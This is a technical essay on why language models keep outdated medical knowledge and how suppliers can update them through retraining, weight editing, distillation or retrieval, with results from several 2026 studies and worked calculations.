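*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test for the hospital. It has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between successive editions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers that no edition recommended, and "I don't know".

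| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining replies were unusable. When GPT-5 answered incorrectly, it chose the outdated advice 84% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Part of the difference may arise because language models wrote the other two wrong answers, which may have been easier to rule out. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the model had learned the old recommendation. The questions also named the year of the guideline, a hint that a doctor's question would seldom contain. The exact percentages are uncertain, since GPT-5's accuracy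 was 79.7% in a later experiment in the same study.

As with the news questions, accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues think this is probably because newer guidelines appear less often in training data. That fits the calculation with the 500 pages. It also explains how GPT-5 could get most of the questions right, because the updated guidelines date from as far back as 2008, and when a change is ten years old, the new advice has had time to appear more often than the old. The risk of an outdated answer is greatest for recent changes, which are also the changes a busy doctor is most likely to ask about.

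Models can retain old advice even when given evidence from the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built on the same collection of guidelines and found 1,709 changed recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change.

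| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The researchers found that Qwen3 4B's common errors included leaving out an essential condition, stating the recommendation too strongly or weakly, and applying it to the wrong patients. About 5.9% of its answers kept advice that the new guideline had withdrawn, and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new advice. In the second kind of error, an assistant could recommend drug B at drug A's dose. A doctor who knows about the switch would see the right drug name and might not check the rest.

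Outright replacements, which include the drug A and drug B example, had the lowest rate of complete answers. Qwen3 4B's answers reflected the change for 94.5% of replacements but included every important part for only 41.1%. This result is only suggestive, because there were 73 replacements and the differences among the 12 types of change were not statistically significant overall.

Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced mixed answers from 4.5% to 2.7% and answers that retained old advice from 5.9% to 4.3%. It made no clear difference to completeness. Two physicians checked 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

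These errors don't measure what is stored in the weights, because the prompt contained the old recommendation and the model may have copied it. The hospital's assistant could face the same situation whenever a patient's notes mention drug A.

### Preferences and rewards age too

Preference data also goes out of date. A reward model scores answers according to what raters preferred when they made their comparisons, even after the guideline changes. Adding new comparisons may not be enough to correct it. Suppose that before the guideline switched from drug A to drug B in March, raters made 1,000 comparisons between an answer recommending A and one recommending B, and preferred A in 900 of them. After the switch, the supplier collects 200 new comparisons, and raters prefer B in 180. In the combined data, raters still preferred A in 920 of 1,200 comparisons.

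Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is higher than B's by $\log(920/280)$, or 1.19. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by $(920/280)^5$, or about 380. If the model had learned about the switch in pretraining and initially recommended B nine times out of ten, RLHF with these comparisons would undo that more recent knowledge, and the model would recommend A about 98% of the time.

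Discarding the 1,000 old comparisons would work much better than trying to outweigh them with new ones, since the 200 new comparisons alone favour B by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. But the supplier has to find the old ones first, and a comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. A search for the drug's name would find the obvious cases but miss others, such as a preference for an answer that lists the blood tests patients need while taking A.

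Policies change in the same way. A hospital might at first want its assistant to refuse nurses' questions about doses, then decide that it should answer them. Every old comparison in which a rater preferred the refusal still rewards refusing. Rubrics are easier to maintain because each criterion states what it rewards and can be edited directly. However, a language model that grades with the rubric has its own training cutoff. If its training text ended before March, it may mark "drug B" as an error unless the prompt includes the new guideline.

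Correcting the labels or the rubric also doesn't change a model already trained on the old ones. The hospital can't tell from a published knowledge cutoff when the raters made their comparisons.

### Whether models notice

An assistant with outdated knowledge would be less dangerous if it warned doctors that its advice might be out of date. To do that reliably, it would need to know today's date and roughly when it learned each fact.

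Models that aren't given the date tend to place the present near the end of their training data. When Shankar asked models for the current date, their answers roughly followed their estimated training cutoffs. The test excluded recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's software adds the real date to every request. That is a sensible precaution, but a model can infer from the date only that time has passed, not which guidelines have changed.

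Models are also poor at attaching dates to facts. For each change in a recommendation, Guan and colleagues gave five models the old and new versions and asked whether each was correct under the guideline in force in every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year for only 3.6% of the changes, and its answers went back and forth irregularly for 78%. The three smallest models never switched cleanly, even in the wrong year. The test is strict, since one wrong answer out of 54 can prevent a clean switch. But the models also did badly when asked directly what an older edition had recommended. Their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for current editions.

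A model's wording can make it harder to judge how old its answer is. Vladika and colleagues noticed that several models cited specific reviews, many of them a decade old, while GPT-4o usually wrote something like "studies have shown". A doctor can look up a named review and check for a newer edition, but can't do that with a vague reference to studies.

Answering "I don't know" is another possible safeguard, but models differ greatly in how often they do it. In the guideline test, GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know". Excluding unusable replies, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know" on 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while GPT-4o did so on only 20%. But GPT-4o also gave the current advice far less often, so it probably chose "I don't know" on some questions it could have answered correctly.

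Guessing does not always decline as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered more factual questions correctly than Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers.

Even a low guessing rate would do little to prevent outdated answers, because a model is most likely to decline when no answer seems probable, as with an obscure name that rarely appeared in its training text. Drug A appeared in hundreds of pages, nearly all of which agreed, so any internal measure of the model's confidence would be high, and even a cautious model could recommend the drug without hesitation.

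## Ways of updating the weights, and what each costs

A model's answers seldom include a warning that its knowledge is out of date, so the supplier has to keep the assistant current. To make the model recommend drug B by changing its weights, the supplier can continue its general training on recent text, edit the weights that produce that one answer, or train it on data built around the changed recommendation.

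### Continued pretraining on newer text

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so the natural way to update that knowledge is to pretrain a little more on recent text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model only on web crawls from between its knowledge cutoff and June 2025. A strict filter for educational value left 6 billion tokens, and a looser one left 40 billion.

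They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of questions that Dai and colleagues generate from news articles. The score was Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. On events after the cutoff, the average score rose by 0.043.

| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change on earlier events | Change on later events |
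|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Every model's average score on thirteen standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its old value, although OLMo 2 7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

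Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the models pretrained on less text for their size gained more. Six models are too few to establish a rule, and repeat runs differed by up to 0.015. If the pattern is real, large models could gain more. The largest K2-Horizon model had about 40 pretraining tokens per weight, far fewer than any model in the table, but Öncel and colleagues tested no model near that size.

This recipe needs fairly little compute. Strict selection of text did as well as looser selection for two of the three models, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. The step size needed more care. Gemma's recall of news peaked at a step size of 0.00003 and had collapsed at 0.0003, even though its average score on the general tests was still rising. A supplier that tuned the step size on general tests alone could therefore fail to notice that the model had lost facts.

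LoRA with a rank of 128 or more came close to full training. It saved memory but not time. The supplier can also remove the adapter if an update goes wrong.

The team also split the new text into three six-month batches and trained Llama 3.2 3B on each in turn. Its score on events from early 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, compared with 0.591 after a single pass over all the new text. Its score on events before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535, so there was no sign of damage building up over the three rounds.

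### Why the drug B problem is harder

Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl had never appeared in an earlier one, so training also repeated much of what the models had already learned. Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to this overlap, and argue that any realistic update from the web would include it. That seems right for a developer refreshing a general model, but a supplier that trains only on a new guideline gets no such protection against forgetting. The overlap also makes it harder to teach a changed recommendation, because many of the revisited pages still recommend drug A.

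Even the best updated model answered only about two-thirds of the true-or-false questions on later events correctly, while guessing would get half right.

Some of the gain may not come from knowledge of the events. The researchers wrote further questions from pages that appeared after the training text ended. No model could have read about those events, yet the average score rose by 0.028, about two-thirds of the gain on Daily Oracle's later events. They take this as evidence that the models had not just memorised articles. It also suggests that much of the improvement came from better background knowledge of the period or from getting better at this kind of question, neither of which would give a doctor the name of the drug.

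The averages also hide a lot of movement in both directions. Gemma corrected 20.6% of the true-or-false answers on later events and got 15.6% wrong that it used to get right. Across 191 such pairs of figures, from different models and settings, a straight line fitted fairly well:

$$\text{share lost} = 0.60 \times \text{share corrected} + 0.025$$

The line predicts that a model that corrects 20% of its answers loses 14.5%. For every 10 more answers a model corrects, it loses about 6 more, and a model that corrects fewer than about 6% would lose more than it gains. Some of these losses come from guessing rather than forgetting. If a model guessed at random on true-or-false questions both before and after training, a quarter of its answers would change from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong, without the model learning or forgetting anything. Many of these models scored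 not far above chance, so the true rate of forgetting is probably lower than the line suggests.

### Repeating the post-training

Öncel and colleagues updated base models, which a hospital can't use directly. The old assistant's SFT and preference training adjusted the weights of the old base model, so the supplier has to repeat both on the new one. To see whether the new knowledge would survive this training, they trained two of their models, with and without the update, on the same public SFT and DPO data. The table shows accuracy on events after the cutoff.

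| Model | True or false, after SFT | True or false, after SFT and DPO | Multiple choice, after SFT | Multiple choice, after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, original | 52% | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 7B, updated | 57% | 59% | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 53% | 56% | 38% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, updated | 55% | 54% | 47% | 48% |

Most, but not all, of the advantage survived. After SFT, the updated Llama's Macro-F1 on true-or-false questions was 0.47, against 0.52 without the update, even though its accuracy was slightly higher. This suggests that it had begun to favour one of the two answers. Öncel and colleagues describe DPO as helping the updated OLMo model and slightly hurting the updated Llama, but it changed each model's overall average by 0.01 or less, which is too little to draw conclusions from.

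Repeating post-training can take far more tokens than the update itself. The K2 Team's SFT used 55 times as many tokens as the strict selection of new text contained. The supplier also has to remove outdated answers and comparisons before repeating post-training.

One shortcut is to train the finished assistant on the new text and skip the rest of the training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a test of this on Qwen3-8B, using the company's internal documents, which no public model could have learned.

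| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone nearly halved the model's score for following instructions. Mixing in ordinary chat helped, but no proportion of chat fully preserved the original behaviour. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of that behaviour.

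On-policy distillation, the repair in the last row, uses the assistant from before the update as a teacher. The updated model answers general chat prompts that have nothing to do with the documents. The teacher then scores every token $y_t$ of each answer:

$$r_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the updated model gives it 0.2, the reward is $\log 3$, or 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is −1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually scores only the whole answer, so scoring each token gives much more feedback per answer. In a separate test on mathematics, a model trained this way matched a teacher trained with reinforcement learning in seven to ten times fewer steps than the teacher had needed.

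In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, however, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied the same repair after SFT on new skills and recovered only part of the lost ability. The idea is nevertheless spreading. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5, a large open model, deals with the same problem between stages of reinforcement learning.

As in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, the teacher still recommends drug A. General chat prompts should do little harm, but any prompt about treating this condition would train the model to recommend drug A again. The supplier would have to exclude such prompts from training or give the teacher the new guideline when it scores them.

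### Releasing the new version

Every update produces a different model, so the last version's test results may not apply to it. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, and the amount varies from run to run. The supplier therefore has to retest refusals after every update, along with the changed recommendation and the neighbouring conditions. If training, testing and approval take ten weeks, the assistant keeps recommending drug A for at least ten weeks after the guideline drops it.

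Regulation can add to the delay if the assistant counts as a medical device. In the United States, the maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and the risks involved. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. Regular guideline updates could fit such a plan, but the maker would have to define the updates, and the tests they must pass, before knowing what the guidelines will say.

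Suppliers also depend on the base model staying available. Thinking Machines published its distillation experiments in October 2025, and by June 2026 it had retired two of the models it used, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-32B, from its training service. The weights of those models are public, so a customer could continue elsewhere. But a supplier that fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service loses the tuned version when the developer withdraws the base model. A LoRA adapter doesn't prevent this, because it consists of changes to one particular set of weights and is useless with another. The supplier can still use its training data and tests, provided both are up to date.

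### Editing single facts

Training on billions of tokens seems excessive when only one recommendation has changed. Knowledge editing tries to change only the weights that produce the old answer. The best-known method is ROME, from Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one matrix $W$ in an MLP layer as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes the name of the condition, the layer computes a list of numbers $k$, called the key. Multiplying $W$ by $k$ gives another list, called the value, which the layer passes on.

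To install drug B, ROME first records the key for the condition, $k_*$, averaged over several sentences that mention it. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "drug B", with a penalty for changing how the model describes the condition in general. Finally, it changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. That problem has an exact solution:

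$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $k k^\top$ over ordinary text, so it records which keys are common. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the value shifts in the same direction, scaled by

$$s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

This factor is 1 for the edited condition and should be close to zero for an unrelated one. If a related condition has a factor of 0.3, it gets 30% of the push towards drug B. The key depends mainly on the condition's name, so a question about the edited condition's symptoms also gets nearly the full push, and only the penalty on $v_*$ protects the answer. MEMIT, from the same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), calculates one joint change for thousands of facts and spreads it over several layers, so each layer changes less.

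Small side effects add up over a long series of edits. Suppose each edit shifts the value for an unrelated condition by 2% of a full edit, in a random direction. Random shifts partly cancel, so after $n$ edits the total is about $0.02\sqrt{n}$, which is 20% of a full edit after 100 edits and 100% after 2,500. If the shifts all go the same way, as they might when many recommendations switch to the same new drug, the total reaches 100% after 50 edits. ROME's formula also gives no special protection to earlier edits, because $C$ describes the text it was measured on, not the facts changed since.

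AlphaEdit, a newer method, changes the weights only in directions that a sample of existing facts does not use. It did badly when Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, used it to put current recommendations from American cancer guidelines into Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on a test of cancer staging (working out how far a cancer has spread) rose only from 57.6% to 57.9%, and the score on HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations with clinicians, fell from 0.247 to 0.087. RECIPE, another editing method, raised staging accuracy to 63.8% but cut the HealthBench Professional score to 0.099.

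These figures show that a set of supposedly local edits can badly damage a small model's general usefulness. We can't tell from them whether the edits worked, because staging is a different task from choosing a treatment.

### Training against the old answer

Huang and colleagues got better results by using LoRA to train on questions that contrasted the current recommendation with the model's own wrong one. They showed the model each recommendation and asked whether it was correct. If the model said no, they asked it for an alternative and an explanation of the difference. In the hospital's case, the model would reject drug B and suggest drug A. The alternative need not come from an older guideline, because the method uses any wrong answer the model gives.

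Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned this material into clinical cases in four formats. The most elaborate format requires the model to match several similar cases to answers from one shared list, so it must decide which cases call for drug B and which still call for drug A.

| Training format | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
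| Fill in a blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Select all correct answers | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Match several cases to a shared list | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |

Matching also came first on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It led short answers by only 2.1 points when just the stage had to be right, but by 7.5 points when the reasoning had to be right too. All four formats included the contrast with the outdated or mistaken answer, so the comparison shows the value of presenting the contrast this way but not whether the contrast itself helps. Clinical reviewers checked a tenth of the questions in each round, and 94.8% of those passed in the final round, so about one in twenty of the unchecked questions may be faulty.

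An updated model can also look worse on an old test. On one set of lung cancer questions, only 43.8% of the answer key still agreed with current guidelines. The model's score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after training with the matching format. A successful update should cause some of that fall, but the test can't separate it from real damage. A supplier that forgot to revise its tests could reject a good update.

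*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the old answer more directly. Its method, SYNAPSE, first trains the model on generated news articles that contain the new facts, then applies DPO to pairs of answers. In some pairs, the preferred answer contains reasoning that leads to the new fact, and the rejected one gives the outdated fact, an invention or an unnecessary "I don't know". In others, "I don't know" is the preferred answer because the model has no information. An extra SFT term raises the probability of the preferred answer, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

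The main test used invented events set in 2030 to 2035, such as a football World Cup and a series of typhoons, which no model could already know. Teaching 542 facts took 210 articles and about 28,000 training pairs, or roughly 50 pairs per fact, plus as many general pairs to preserve ordinary behaviour. The three models then answered 65% to 79% of the questions correctly, while plain fine-tuning methods got about 12% right. SYNAPSE was best at questions about the consequences of events and weaker on exact figures such as wind speeds, so it would probably be weaker on doses too.

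Without the general pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PopQA fell from 33.0% to 26.8%. With them, it fell only to 31.1%.

Invented future events add facts without replacing any. In a smaller experiment that did replace some, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 deliberately false changes to well-known facts, such as moving a country to another continent. They also wrote questions about the same or similar subjects whose answers should not change, and trained the model with and without examples of this kind.

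| Training data | Changed facts | Consequences of the changes | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 1.2% | 2.0% | 54.1% |
| Changed facts only | 73.1% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Unchanged facts only | 0.9% | 3.0% | 58.7% |
| Both sets | 85.0% | 77.0% | 52.1% |

Training on the changes alone ruined the model's answers about neighbouring facts. Adding unchanged examples nearly repaired those answers and also improved the changed ones. The hospital might see less damage, because a new first-line drug would contradict far less of a model's knowledge than false geography does. Still, this is the clearest evidence yet for including training questions whose answer is still drug A.

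### Learning from a better-informed copy

Kaplan and colleagues used an earlier copy of the model as the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues instead give the teacher the new information. Teacher and student are nearly the same model, but the teacher also sees a correct answer or a source text $c$ in its prompt. The student answers the question $x$ without that help, and training brings its token probabilities closer to the teacher's:

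$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

In practice, the team found that measuring the divergence in the other direction worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as the student learns. Like the MixSD method described earlier, this approach keeps the training targets close to what the model would naturally write. On a set of software-tool tasks, the teacher solved 100% with a worked example in its prompt, while the unaided model solved 42%. Measured by KL divergence, the teacher's answers were also about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained with ordinary SFT.

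The researchers tested whether Qwen2.5 7B could learn new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. Before training, the model could answer none of the questions.

| Method | All details correct | Questions that use the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
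| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

One indirect question was which countries had needed international aid in 2025. The comparison understates what continued pretraining can do, because it used the articles without the rewriting that makes such training effective. The gain over SFT is more informative, because SFT also used a large set of questions and answers.

The team also trained one model on chemistry questions, then software tools, then clinical reasoning. Self-distillation kept all three skills, whereas with SFT each skill decayed once training moved on to the next. Self-distillation also suits models that reason before answering. When the medical training data contained answers without reasoning, SFT cut the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its replies much shorter, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

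The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as much time. It also relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but scored four points higher with 7 billion weights and seven points higher with 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. In a hospital, a doctor could take such a phrase to mean that the assistant had just consulted the guideline. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly removed these phrases.

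This experiment didn't test replacing old knowledge with new, which the update to drug B requires. The disasters were new to the model, and the three successive tasks were separate skills. A supplier would still want to know what happens when the model learns B in place of A and, two years later, C in place of B.

Researchers at Google have gone further by changing the model's structure to make room for new knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Hope, which has a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks absorb recent text and slow ones keep older knowledge. A fast block's next update can erase what it has just learned, so shortly before that update the model enters a phase the researchers call sleep, in which it receives no outside text.

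Sleep has two stages. In the first, the system adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block. It then trains only those weights so that the updated model reproduces the outputs of the model before the update. Because the older weights in the slow block stay fixed, the transfer shouldn't overwrite what they store. The system then clears the small additions it made to the fast block during earlier sleeps so they can be reused.

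In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training text about what it has recently read. Reinforcement learning rewards text that improves the model's later answers. This stage extends SEAL, which Tang and colleagues compared with their own method.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
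| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

The figures give accuracy on questions about short Wikipedia passages, without the passages in the prompt. Without dreaming, the gain shrank by 78% for one passage and 70% for 200, so most of the learning came from the self-written text and relatively little from the new memory structure. More text of this kind might help more than a better structure would. Tang and colleagues reached 91.3% with fixed prompts and an ordinary model on a test with 974 questions, the same number as in the 200-passage test. They generated 120 million tokens, while Behrouz and colleagues used five pieces of text per passage.

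The memory structure helped more in a test of learning two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its prompt alone lost most of its ability to translate them, while the version with the most sleep stages did nearly as well as when it had learned each language separately. A supplier couldn't simply apply this to an existing assistant, because it would first need a model whose blocks update at different rates.

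## Keeping changing facts outside the weights

The alternative to retraining is to keep the guideline in a document and have software add it to the prompt each time a doctor asks a question. One guideline of 10,000 tokens fits easily, but 500 of that length total 5 million tokens, five times what Claude Fable 5.1 accepts, so the software usually has to select a few passages. This step is retrieval. When a model then writes an answer from the passages, researchers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

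### From the new guideline to the answer

In March, a staff member adds the new guideline to the hospital's collection, and software cuts it into passages. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used 1,000-token passages that overlapped by 300 tokens, so that a sentence split at one boundary would usually appear whole in the next passage. This method splits the guideline into 14 passages. An embedding model turns each passage $b$ into a list of numbers $e(b)$, which is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the software stores the list with the text.

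When a doctor asks what to prescribe first, the same embedding model turns the question $q$ into a list $e(q)$. The software then scores every stored passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results:

$$\text{sim}(q, b) = \langle e(q),\, e(b) \rangle$$

The software keeps the passages with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues kept 20, then used a second model, called a reranker, to compare each one more closely with the question and choose the best four. The software pastes these, including the sentence about drug B, above the doctor's question, and the language model answers from them.

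The staff member also has to remove the old guideline or mark it as withdrawn. The old and new sentences about first-line treatment may differ by a single letter, so the two passages will get almost the same score.

### Retrieval compared with training

Most later work starts from the comparison Ovadia, Brief and colleagues made in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training text ended. They either let each model consult the relevant Wikipedia articles or continued its pretraining on them.

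| Model | Unchanged | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better, but the test favored it because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the same collection, so a matching passage always existed. The training was also weak by later standards, with only ten paraphrases of each passage. When Tang and colleagues used far more rewriting, training matched the results of putting the passages in the prompt. More surprisingly, training on the articles made every model worse at using them (last column), so a supplier shouldn't assume that combining training with retrieval is safer.

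Yang and colleagues asked harder questions, which required combining several facts about events in 2024. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

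SFT seems to beat retrieval here, but I would not read the result that way without the set-up.

Two language models each wrote questions from the same event descriptions, and the team trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so SFT training covered the events in the test. SFT also used an extra output layer for choosing among the options. It raised Mistral's accuracy from about 35% to about 80% on a set of science questions that didn't involve recent events, so much of the gain from SFT probably came from learning to take this kind of test. It is clearer that continued pretraining on the raw text barely helped, while retrieval more than doubled accuracy.

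### Facts that change more than once

A hospital sometimes needs the old answer too, as when a pharmacist reviewing a January prescription has to know that drug A was still first-line then. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 513 dated facts from 2024 and 2025, such as who became the world's richest person and on what day. Some questions require one of these facts, some require several dates for the same subject, and some combine subjects. Another 111 questions are about events before 2024. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ended in December 2023.

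| Method | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | Before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 45.9% |
| ROME | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| MEMIT | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| WISE | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.8% |
| LoRA | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 35.1% |
| Plain retrieval | 80.3% | 39.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% |
| Repeated retrieval | 64.5% | 47.2% | 32.2% | 6.3% |
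| Chronos | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.5% |

The editing methods ROME and MEMIT made the model worse at single-date questions, and a third, WISE, barely changed its performance. In one example, the title of richest person changed hands four times in six months, but the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk for all five dates. LoRA taught the model most of the single facts but damaged its older knowledge, and the model could rarely combine the facts it had learned.

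Plain retrieval did slightly better than LoRA on questions about a single date. Questions about several dates were still hard, partly because the software supplied only four facts per question, while a subject typically had three to seven.

The score on older facts fell from 46% to 11% because the prompt told the model to answer using only the retrieved facts, and the collection contained only facts from 2024 and 2025. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the model still had the answer to a question about 2014 but was told not to use it. GPT-4o fell further, from 61% to 10%. A hospital can avoid this by telling the model to use the guideline where it applies, and otherwise to answer from general knowledge and say so. Forbidding a model to use its own knowledge can also bias comparisons in favour of retrieval. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026)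 attributes the large benefit it measured partly to placing this restriction on its baseline.

Chronos, the method Liu and colleagues propose, first works out which period a question concerns. It then ranks facts by both similarity and date:

$$\text{score} = 0.75\,\text{sim} + 0.25\,e^{-\Delta/180}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of days between the fact's date and that period. For example, a doctor might ask about current treatment in September. The old guideline is five years old and has a similarity of 0.82, while the new one is 180 days old and has a similarity of 0.80. The old guideline ranks higher on similarity alone, but with the date included it scores 0.62 and the new one scores 0.69.

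Chronos also prompts the model to write down relevant dated facts from memory, adds them to the retrieved ones, and sorts them all by date. Without this step, GPT-4o's accuracy on events before 2024 fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The date term mattered less, adding 8.7 points on questions about several dates. Chronos needs several model calls per question and retrieves facts for each subject separately, so some of its lead may come from having more evidence.

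The models tested were old because the team needed ones whose training text ended before 2024. The other two were GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models would probably be better at putting dated facts in order. The test was easier than a hospital's task in one respect, because each stored fact was a single clean line with a date.

### Missing and outdated passages

A doctor who types "first-line tx?" without naming the condition gives the retrieval software little to match. Unless the software requires a minimum match score, it will return its usual number of passages even if none is relevant. Those passages can make the model's answer worse. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests of six models in which adding a passage to the prompt, even an unrelated one, caused the models not to use an answer they had learned in training in more than 60% of cases.

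Searching again doesn't always find what is missing. *ITER* (2026) found that 54.9% of the documents a model had already opened came up again in a later search, because the search software received only the latest query. Documents with new evidence can rank below ones the model has already used.

Outdated documents are a harder problem, because they are relevant and often well written. *HoH* (2025) tested models on about 96,000 questions with a collection of both current and old documents. The models tended to give confident wrong answers when they encountered outdated information. In a hospital, outdated documents would include leaflets and lecture notes that still quote the old guideline.

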